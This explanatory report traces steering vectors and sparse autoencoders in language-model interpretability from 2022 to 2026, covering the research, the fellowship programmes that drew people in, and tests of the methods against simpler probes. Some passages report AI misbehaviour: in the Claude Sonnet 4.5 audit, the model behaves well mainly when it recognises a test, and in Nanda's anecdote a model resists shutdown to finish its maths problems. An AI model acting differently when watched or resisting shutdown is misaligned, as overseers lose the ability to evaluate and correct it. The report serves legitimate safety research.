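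In 2025, steering vectors did better in work where prompting was not an adequate substitute. Anthropic's research on persona vectors automated the difference-of-means method for character traits such as sycophancy. A language model is given a description of a trait and writes one set of prompts to encourage it and another to discourage it. The difference in mean activations between the two sets gives the vector. The researchers used these vectors to detect when fine-tuning was changing a model's character. They also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training would push the weights less in that direction. They tested these methods on fairly small open models.

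The best-known application was in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers made a vector for this awareness from contrasting prompts and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. Google DeepMind adds that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did no better despite the effort invested in them.

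AxBench was a poor guide to whether steering can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, because it tested behaviors that people can easily request in a prompt. Telling a model that it isn't being tested may not work, and may even make it more likely to treat the situation as a test. Subtracting a vector doesn't depend on the model accepting such a statement. Developers could also build more realistic tests, but Google DeepMind expects that to become very difficult as models improve.

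An auditor can also tolerate faults that would rule out steering in a product. A vector that works on only some prompts, or makes the writing a little worse, may still expose misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed. A company steering every answer it gave to customers would need the vector to work nearly every time.

The 8 per cent is harder to interpret, though. A vector made by subtraction contains everything that differs between the prompts, so this one may have carried concepts related to misalignment. Subtracting it could then have made the model behave worse directly, regardless of any change in test awareness. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect, but not whether the concepts in this vector affected behaviour directly. It would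 be more informative to subtract the awareness vector in situations where the model shows no sign of test awareness. If misbehaviour rose just as much there, the loss of awareness could not be the explanation.

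## The rise of sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

A probe or a steering vector captures one property, which a researcher has to choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands or millions of directions at once, without labels, and researchers hope that each will represent one of the concepts a model uses.

### Superposition

Few neurons, the units that make up each layer of a language model, have a single clear meaning, which makes it hard to read the model's concepts directly from them. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

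A year earlier, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had explored a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have entries. The team, mostly at Anthropic, trained tiny networks to store five artificial concepts in two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important as arrows at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

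These arrows interfere with one another because neighbours are only 72 degrees apart. If one concept is active with a strength of 1, the reading along a neighbouring arrow is 0.31, even though that arrow's concept is absent. The network can ignore weak readings like this. But if two concepts whose arrows are 144 degrees apart are active together, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent concept between them is 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. This is usually the case because most concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come up in very little text.

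The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with a few thousand neurons could store far more concepts than it has neurons. Each neuron would then respond a little to many concepts.

Elhage and colleagues thought it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, are not proof of superposition, because Bricken and colleagues later found them in models trained in a way that ruled out superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, still lists open questions about superposition in trained networks.

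### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, the concepts are directions in the activations, and researchers have to find out which ones. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of latents, and a decoder, which uses the latents to rebuild the activation:

latent i = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

rebuilt x = latent₁·d₁ + latent₂·d₂ + latent₃·d₃ + …

Each latent has its own detecting weights eᵢ, constant bᵢ and direction dᵢ, all of which come from training. The directions form the dictionary. (Many versions also add a constant to the rebuilt activation.) Training makes the following loss as small as possible over millions or billions of activations:

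loss = (squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the latents)

The second term is the sparsity penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could use every latent a little and none would need to mean anything.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With latents of 3 and 3.8, the rebuilt activation is (3, 3.8), so the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. If λ is 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (3 + 3.8) = 0.068, and the loss is 0.108. Now suppose the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8). A single latent of 5 rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.05. Training therefore favours directions that match common activations. But (0.6, 0.8) might represent one concept or two that often occur together, and the loss is the same in both cases.

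The encoder is simple, so it takes little compute to run on huge amounts of data. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a stronger method might recover concepts that the model itself could not access. But the encoder's simplicity limits what it can recover from a layer of a given width. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active concepts to recover every combination of them, while slower search methods can succeed with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. In a progress update from early 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called the encoder a weak function with a range of issues.

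Researchers soon tried to improve the basic design:

- The gated version by Rajamanoharan and colleagues separates the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its strength, because the sparsity penalty otherwise makes active latents too small.
- Top-K drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents for each token, while Batch Top-K applies the limit across many tokens, so that some can use more than others.
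- Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several models at once, which can show which concepts the models share.

Another problem was "dead" latents, which stop responding to any input during training. Anthropic suggested reviving them with an extra loss term called ghost grads. Google DeepMind's team found that ghost grads worked less well than resetting dead latents, and became competitive only after the team made a correction to the method.

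### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers had already used sparse autoencoders on images. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes work from 2011 and 2014 that found latents for features such as edges. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge applied the method to superposition in an interim report in late 2022, learning a large dictionary from a one-layer language model. Others partly replicated their work in 2023 and extended it to a six-layer model.

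In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for which they trained dictionaries on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To rate a latent, they showed GPT-4 texts that activated it and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts, and the latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The third responded to the letter "W" and words beginning with it.

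On average, the latents scored much better than neurons, random directions or PCA directions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. The dictionaries also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the difference between choosing each token from 25 equally likely options and choosing it from 40.

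The following month, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used a one-layer model with 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. A team member rated 162 neurons and latents, without knowing which were which, for how consistently they matched an explanation. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

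The dictionary preserved 79 per cent of what the layer contributed to the model's predictions. A much larger dictionary of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these figures because they expected a long tail of rare concepts, with each further gain requiring more latents than the last. Neel Nanda also found many interpretable latents in an outside replication, but more than half of his latents were almost never active.

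Anthropic was optimistic in its announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, which said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". This was a big claim to base on a one-layer model, though the company presented it as a feeling and the Pythia results gave it some support. The engineering was daunting. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary for one layer of a larger model might have 20 billion weights, and that training it could cost more than training the model.

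Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed in May 2024 that the method could at least run on a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that were dead |
|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% |
| About 4 million | 35% |
| About 34 million | 65% |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. Anthropic later amplified this latent in a public demonstration called Golden Gate Claude. Other latents responded to deception, flattery, security flaws in code and biological weapons.

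On the day of publication, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features". The largest dictionary had about 12 million latents that weren't dead, but nobody had checked that people could understand millions of them. Templeton and colleagues had also chosen the first four latents they examined closely for being easy to interpret.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-4 in June 2024, using the Top-K design. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models. Researchers without a large computing budget could now study latents without training their own dictionaries, and much of the later testing used this collection. The dictionaries for the chat models were trained on ordinary text laid out as user prompts, not on real conversations with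 a chatbot, which may have affected some of those tests. Smith and colleagues later suspected that these dictionaries had missed concepts specific to chat.

### The hope of a complete inventory

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They did not know how to show this, but thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. With a complete list of a model's concepts, researchers could search for dangerous ones and try to show that certain harmful mechanisms were absent. They might also catch dangers that nobody had thought of. Cunningham and colleagues called this goal "enumerative safety" and described it as an ambitious dream. They hoped their paper was a step towards it.

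A guarantee of this kind requires a nearly complete list of latents with correct descriptions. Researchers also need to know how the model uses each concept, because any model that can follow a crime novel needs some representation of lying. Templeton and colleagues similarly warned readers not to infer too much from the deception latents, since a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone.

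There were already reasons to doubt that a complete list was possible. Bricken and colleagues found that latents split as the dictionary grew. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. They conjectured that small dictionaries might summarize an ideal set of concepts, but conceded that there might be no correct number. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no obvious best setting, and took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

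A more modest hope was that sparse autoencoders would find things nobody had thought to look for. Of the three base64 latents, for example, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third puzzled the researchers until they realised it responded to base64 that encoded readable text. Nobody would have trained a probe for this, because nobody knew the model made the distinction. *Position* argues that sparse autoencoders are best suited to discovering unknown concepts.

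Evidence that sparse autoencoders' dictionaries are incomplete does little to weaken the hope of using them for discovery. A dictionary that misses half of a model's concepts can't support a claim that the model has no dangerous ones, but it may still turn up something surprising that researchers can then check in other ways.

### What researchers had measured by the end of 2024

Nearly all the evidence concerned how closely dictionaries reconstructed activations, how few latents they needed, and how well people or language models could describe those latents. These measures were sensible while the method was still hard to get working, but they did not test whether the latents were useful.

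Google DeepMind's team considered automated ratings useful but warned that they might introduce systematic biases. Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any other measure they had, yet felt they were "wandering in the dark" without a systematic way to recognise good latents. In August 2024, Anthropic was still working on how to evaluate interpretability, according to that month's *Circuits Updates*.

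Hardly anyone had tested sparse autoencoders on a downstream task against a strong, simple method. Cunningham and colleagues came fairly close. They edited a model's activations to change the name it would use to complete a sentence, and needed to alter fewer sparse autoencoder latents than PCA directions. But the number of directions matters mainly to someone who already wants to explain the model in those terms. The steering demonstrations showed that latents affected a model's behaviour, but did not show that they controlled it better than a prompt would. Later comparisons, such as AxBench and the harmful-requests study, were mostly disappointing.

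Stephen Casper, who had led the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, asked early on whether sparse autoencoders were useful. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on them, each with a probability. He was 99 per cent sure, for example, that people would judge whether the texts that activated latents seemed coherent. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, the first three predictions came true, but the other seven, which mostly concerned practical uses such as finding and fixing harmful behaviour, did not.

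In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but wrote that it "underperformed my expectations". He was beginning to worry that "safety washing", or using research to look responsible, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. His predictions are reasonable evidence that the paper showed less practical use than he had expected, but weak evidence of the company's motives. One reply to his post pointed out that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments but could not have tested the method on a model of that size, which is a fair reason for Anthropic to have started by testing it at scale.

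Traders on a small Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no", as it would have for any number below eight.

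## How demonstrations, laboratories and fellowships drew researchers in, 2022 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders attracted many new researchers before anyone had shown that they helped much with downstream tasks. Striking demonstrations, Anthropic's backing, mentorship programmes and money may all have drawn them in. But researchers rarely record why they chose a topic, so most of the evidence is indirect and consists of dates, numbers of fellows and the recollections of people involved.

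### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024. Later that week, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes some typical answers. The model told users who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

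In a post of the same name, Willison called Golden Gate Claude "absurdly fun and weird" and reported that its first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate". The following week, in *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the UCSF NeuroAI Lab picked out the bridge experiment as one of the most striking results in Anthropic's paper.

The demonstration showed that the latent's label correctly described both what activated it and what it did to the model's output. Templeton and colleagues had chosen the label by looking at the text and images that activated the latent, and such a label can be wrong about the latent's effect on output. Anthropic also stressed, fairly, that it had made a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations rather than telling the model to play a part or training it further. But an ordinary instruction can also make a model talk about a bridge, so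 the demonstration gave no reason to think that steering worked better than prompting.

The bridge demonstration showed much less about safety. Anthropic wrote that it could adjust latents for dangerous code, criminal activity and deception in the same way, and that with further research this could help make models safer. The bridge is an easy case because anyone can see whether the model is talking about it. If turning up a deception latent made a model lie, researchers would know that the latent can cause lying, but not whether it is active every time the model lies, so a low reading would not be evidence of honesty.

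The dictionary might also lack the latent that matters. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a rough comparison of the smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries with the largest. Of 22 safety-related latents in the smallest, only 7 had some counterpart in the largest. One reader made this count from published examples, so it may have missed some matches.

In the comments on *EIS XIII*, a reader asked Stephen Casper whether the steering examples counted as a practical task. He replied that a better experiment would start with a list of changes to make to the model, then test whether sparse autoencoders could make them as effectively as existing methods. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because sparse autoencoders need so much computation before anyone can use them.

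Anthropic tested steering more carefully that autumn in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers raised and lowered each of 29 latents connected with social bias and political views, and measured the effect on tests of bias and general knowledge. Moderate steering did little harm to the model's knowledge, and two latents, one for neutrality and one for considering several perspectives, lowered the bias scores in all nine categories of one test.

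The bridge latent was an unusually tidy example, and other effects were hard to predict. Turning up a latent that responded to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. A latent for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration more than a latent for immigration did. In a small comparison, prompting had about as many side effects as steering. Anthropic explained that it had chosen latents by the texts that activate them, and that there is no inherent reason for those texts to match the latents' effects on the output.

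At least one team directly took up the idea behind Golden Gate Claude. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues opened their poster for *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* with the question "Remember Golden Gate Claude?" They tested whether the same technique could stop a model from complying with harmful requests. Turning up latents for refusal made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but it also lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

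Many newcomers were already working on interpretability before the Golden Gate Claude demonstration in May 2024, so it does not explain the initial influx. In March 2024, fellows of MATS, a mentorship programme in Berkeley, presented their research to one another. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024) reported that 52 per cent of the talks were about interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer networks and includes most work on sparse autoencoders, accounted for 37 per cent of all talks. Golden Gate Claude may have brought in more people and made sparse autoencoders famous outside the field.

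### Anthropic's backing and Amodei's essay

Anthropic had supported this kind of research since its founding. Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling up sparse autoencoders had been a major priority for its interpretability team in the eight months before their paper. One of the paper's 26 authors, Hoagy Cunningham, had led the independent work on the Pythia models that was published in September 2023. His authorship is direct evidence that Anthropic attracted people who worked on the method, but weaker evidence that it drew people to the method, since Cunningham had already chosen it.

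Casper thought Anthropic also promoted its research too hard. He complained in *EIS XIII* that each new interpretability result came with a batch of posts from the company and its employees announcing exciting progress. He blamed this publicity for a policy memo from a16z, a venture capital firm, which claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. A commenter replied that Anthropic had never called the problem solved and that a16z was at fault. Casper accepted most of this, but still thought that broad claims in Anthropic's papers contributed to the misunderstanding. Neither had evidence about what researchers, as opposed to investors or politicians, concluded from the publicity.

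In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave interpretability its clearest endorsement in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that researchers needed to understand AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic was "doubling down" and wanted to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

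Amodei also said it was an ideal time to join the field and suggested that academics, independent researchers and especially neuroscientists consider it, because much of the work needs little computing power. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and mentioned that his own team was hiring.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced that it was moving away from sparse autoencoders. That doesn't quite contradict Amodei's statement, because he was endorsing a whole field and sparse autoencoders are only one method in it. By then he was most excited about circuits, which are chains of latents that show how a model gets from a question to an answer. But Anthropic's work on circuits grew out of sparse autoencoders, and Amodei presented those as a breakthrough without mentioning DeepMind's disappointing results.

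Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is roughly the size of the largest dictionary, dead latents included. He was more careful elsewhere, acknowledging "a gap from abstract theory to practical value" and saying that 30 million would be only a small fraction of the concepts a model probably contains.

It is hard to show that the essay changed what anyone worked on. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, quoted it approvingly but was already in the field. Applications to MATS rose from 429 for the winter of 2023–24 to about 2,200 for the summer of 2026, but the later figure covers policy, theory and computing infrastructure as well as interpretability, and interest in AI safety was growing for many other reasons.

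A guest commentary published that May, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), blamed Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers" for the attention the field received. Its author wanted funding to depend on results, and thought the field had produced almost none so far. The commentary lists several interpretability methods that disappointed people, but it gives no figures showing that Anthropic's opinions determined where researchers or money went. The author also had a stake in the argument, having worked on representation engineering, the alternative the commentary recommends.

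### How fellowships choose projects

The evidence is better for mentorship programmes, because they keep records and decide fairly directly what a newcomer will work on. MATS chooses mentors first. Drew and colleagues wrote that its leaders consider how much a mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it could open a new direction. The leaders then divide places among the mentors, who select their own fellows. The mentor most often shapes the project, and some mentors assign a topic or offer a list.

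The 37 per cent therefore reflects the choice of mentors as well as what newcomers wanted. MATS was aware of the risk. It had about 60 fellows when Drew and colleagues estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, and they worried that favouring one style of research could unintentionally steer the whole field.

Neel Nanda, who later led the DeepMind team that stepped back from sparse autoencoders, had the best-documented group. Applicants for that winter's group spent about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. He took 30 of them into an online training course, where they heard lectures on sparse autoencoders, read *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity* together, and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful. They then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint. The 10 who did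 best joined the main programme and made up about 16 per cent of its fellows. Another 14 people took the course knowing they could not win a place.

agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the sheer number of excitable young people he mentored. The author admits to not having followed the excitement at its peak, so this is partly second-hand. The numbers make it plausible, since more than 40 people took Nanda's course in a single winter in what was still a small field. But they had all chosen to apply to an interpretability researcher, and most had already spent hours on an interpretability problem. The course probably did more to turn interested people towards sparse autoencoders than to interest them in interpretability.

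Fellowships helped start at least one other method. When MATS asked mentors about their greatest impact, one named "the whole line of steering vectors" and traced it to an earlier cohort. This is the mentor's own estimate, and someone else might have developed steering vectors anyway.

Other programmes match people to projects in similar ways. MATS says that Anthropic's mentors run a joint group in which they pitch projects, fellows may pitch their own, and the organisers match people by interest. Many of these fellows later work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a safety organisation, which gives newcomers a practical reason to work on whatever these employers want. SPAR, another mentorship programme, listed 137 projects from mentors for spring 2026. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* invites people with little research experience to join projects online, including some on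 interpretability.

### Why newcomers found the method convenient

In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that mechanistic interpretability attracted more people than it would if researchers were spread efficiently. He called it "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people find hard to resist. He also thought it had better teaching material than newer areas such as AI control, which tries to keep models from doing harm even if they are misaligned.

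The work also requires few resources. Training a sparse autoencoder can take a lot of compute, but Nanda pointed out that researchers need to train it only once and can then reuse it many times with little compute. With one of the free Gemma Scope dictionaries, a newcomer could find the latents that respond to a few prompts, amplify one and read the model's output. O'Brien and colleagues found their refusal latents with a single prompt. Nanda added that people need to be comfortable with linear algebra and probability but don't need a mathematics degree. He also said he liked the field's short feedback loops.

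By comparison, a newcomer studying debate as a training method would need to train models against a judge and check whether the judge was being fooled. That is difficult in a two-week sprint, or even in a ten-week MATS research phase.

Newcomers also needed publications. At the end of the 2023–24 winter programme, more than 60 per cent of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI safety, the most common obstacle named. Researchers could evaluate a new sparse autoencoder design by the method's own measures, without first beating a baseline on a downstream task. This may help explain why there were many new designs but few practical comparisons, although no survey seems to have asked fellows about it.

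### How many people moved

No programme seems to publish a yearly count of its projects by method, so nobody can trace the rise and fall of sparse autoencoders among newcomers precisely. MATS comes closest. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reported that about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. In the next cohort, 37 per cent of talks involved mechanistic interpretability. The two cohorts are hard to compare because the first figure is a share of projects rather than talks, and the mentors had also changed.

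Nanda had 10 MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24 and told Wiblin in 2025 that he took about eight every six months. The programme had 98 fellows that summer (MATS, 2025), so his share had fallen from about 16 per cent to about 8, mainly because the programme had grown. These figures don't show how many of his fellows were still using sparse autoencoders.

Estimates of the field's size vary. In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin wrote that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Goodfire guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time. Both estimates could be right if many of the hundreds are students or work part time. However, Goodfire was arguing for more investment, which gave it a reason to make the field look small.

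*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the yearly survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers apply simple tools such as probes and steering to practical safety problems. Its list of names for this category includes Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the list doesn't show who does the work every day.

SPAR's project labels are no easier to use. SPAR tags a project on detecting harmful intentions through representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, AI control and alignment. Counting the projects tagged as interpretability would therefore reveal little about sparse autoencoders in particular.

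### Grants and companies

Money doesn't seem to have been the main attraction for fellows. In the winter of 2023–24 they received $4,800 a month. When MATS surveyed former fellows, the average respondent said they would have come for $2,160, and 35 per cent said they would have come for nothing. The respondents had already chosen to take part, and some had savings or jobs to return to, so the survey can't show how many others the pay attracted or put off.

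Grants probably mattered more for staying in the field. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, supported 30 of the 42 fellows who asked it to fund a few more months of research. MATS considered outside funding, the mentor's endorsement and the fellow's research plan when it decided who could stay on. Fellows whose mentors supported a popular method could therefore continue working on it, but the figures aren't divided by topic, so they don't show that the fund preferred interpretability.

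Some of the money came through people with an interest in the method. MATS wrote that it could not have run the winter programme without its donors, and particularly thanked Tristan Hume, who directed grants through the platform Manifund. Hume co-wrote both *Toy Models of Superposition* and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. There is no sign that he asked for more interpretability projects, and MATS announced in the same report that it would reduce the share of such projects. This counts against the charge that funders connected with Anthropic kept interpretability at the top.

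Companies have had commercial reasons to promote interpretability. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, without naming them or giving amounts, and hoped interpretability would give it an advantage over competitors. He expected this to be most valuable in industries where customers want explanations for a model's decisions. Goodfire called for "radically more investment, energy, and talent" in interpretability, which would also benefit Goodfire. In October 2025 it announced its own fellowship. By then it was developing other methods alongside sparse autoencoders, so its growth didn't necessarily mean more people were working on the older method.

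### The case for training people together

Concentration helps people who are learning. A group that shares tools, reading lists and an experienced mentor can start experiments within days, and members can check one another's work. Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that he had helped 8 to 10 people from one training course who had not won a place in the main programme to write papers based on their sprint projects. He also reported that the median participant considered the course 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Participants had worked hard to get into the course, so their ratings may have been generous.

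What people learn from working on a method can outlast it. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that sometimes prevented its operators from shutting it down, which had looked like possible self-preservation. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its assigned mathematics problems. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. They relied on the habit of changing one thing at a time to test an explanation, which interpretability researchers practise constantly, and didn't need a sparse autoencoder.

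Mentors can also redirect a group quickly when they change their minds. In May 2024, ten months before DeepMind's announcement, Drew and colleagues announced that MATS would support fewer projects in mechanistic interpretability and more on evaluations, scalable oversight and AI control. They wanted a different balance of projects and were not responding to failed tests. In early 2025, Nanda published a list of topics for applicants, *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited*, which opened with models that reason at length before answering. The deadline was 28 February, so applicants could read about his new interests before his team's public statement in March. He noted that some of these models were small enough to study easily, an attraction that earlier topics had shared.

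Current applicants are easier to redirect than people who have already left. Nanda said in the interview that some researchers were still taking apart small networks trained on simple algorithms, work that had been popular three years earlier but that he no longer considered very productive. He also doubted that people could move between subfields as easily as those who argue about neglected areas assume, and thought he would be much less effective in another subfield.

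Selection rules can make it even harder for researchers to change topics. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS scored applicants for empirical research partly on their research skills. It multiplied that part of the score by 1 if their experience closely matched the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was related, and by 0.6 if it was distant. The rule helps mentors find people who can start quickly, but somebody who has spent two years on sparse autoencoders may score higher by applying to work on them again than by choosing a new topic.

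## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods, 2024 to 2026

While newcomers were still taking up sparse autoencoders, a few groups began to check whether the method could do anything useful that simpler ones couldn't. In early 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues searched for practical tests for their paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They found three encouraging results, each from a close study of a single example, and only two discouraging ones. In one of the discouraging tests, from 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons by fixing the values of related latents, and found that simpler methods worked better.

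### Harmful requests

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help catch a deceptive model, they should already help with easier tasks. They chose to test them on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, partly because they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage there. A linear probe uses thousands of numbers, so it can easily learn accidental patterns in its training data, and a probe that uses only a few of the autoencoder's latents is less likely to. If those latents stood for concepts such as violence and danger, the probe should also keep working when the prompts changed.

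The team used a sparse autoencoder to turn the model's layer 20 activations into latents. They picked the latents whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, then trained a classifier on those alone, using the same prompts as for the linear probe.

No single latent could separate the two groups of prompts, even in the training set. With about 20 latents, the classifier fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. Elsewhere in the post, the team says five or more were nearly enough. But the classifier did clearly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, where the linear probe was still nearly perfect.

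Google had trained these dictionaries on ordinary text, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on real chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new dictionaries from scratch on chat data did no better, nor did resetting some of the latents or adding the probe's training prompts to the data.

Some of the loss came from the dictionaries discarding information that hardly mattered for the training prompts but mattered once the prompts changed. In a further experiment, the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations, which draw on all the latents at once. On familiar kinds of prompts, it scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations. On the out-of-distribution prompts, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned dictionaries.

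Smith and colleagues were not certain why the sparse probes generalised badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionaries may lack some of those concepts or represent them poorly. Some latents may also respond to accidental patterns in the data, in which case a probe with few latents could pick one of them as easily as a latent that responds to real signs of harm. In an early version of the data, for example, one of the best latents responded to question marks, which is how the team discovered that accidental pattern. Cleaning the data presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders.

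The sparse autoencoders could also at best have matched the probe in this test, because the probe made almost no mistakes. The result is good evidence that they were a poor choice for this task, but it says little about other tasks because the test covered only one concept in one model.

### Probing with scarce, unbalanced and noisy data

Kantamneni and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders more chances to outperform simpler methods by collecting 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the team, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also worked on the harmful-requests study, so the two results aren't entirely independent.

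The five baselines were logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on activations simplified with PCA, a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees and a small neural network. Trying many probes and reporting the best test score inflates the result. To avoid this, the team did what a careful user would do and, for each dataset, picked the method that did best on validation examples, then recorded its score on separate test examples. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with sparse autoencoder probes added.

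With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the test score because a probe may do well on the validation examples by chance.

The team had expected that result and thought sparse autoencoders would help more when good data were hard to get. They tried four such conditions:

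- as few as two training examples;
- classes so unbalanced that one made up only 5 per cent of the data;
- random errors in up to half of the training labels;
- test prompts that differed from the training prompts, for instance because they were in another language.

Sparse autoencoders did not improve performance on average in any of these settings. Validation scores would have been misleading for the noisy and shifted data, so the team compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and the sparse autoencoder probe often generalised worse.

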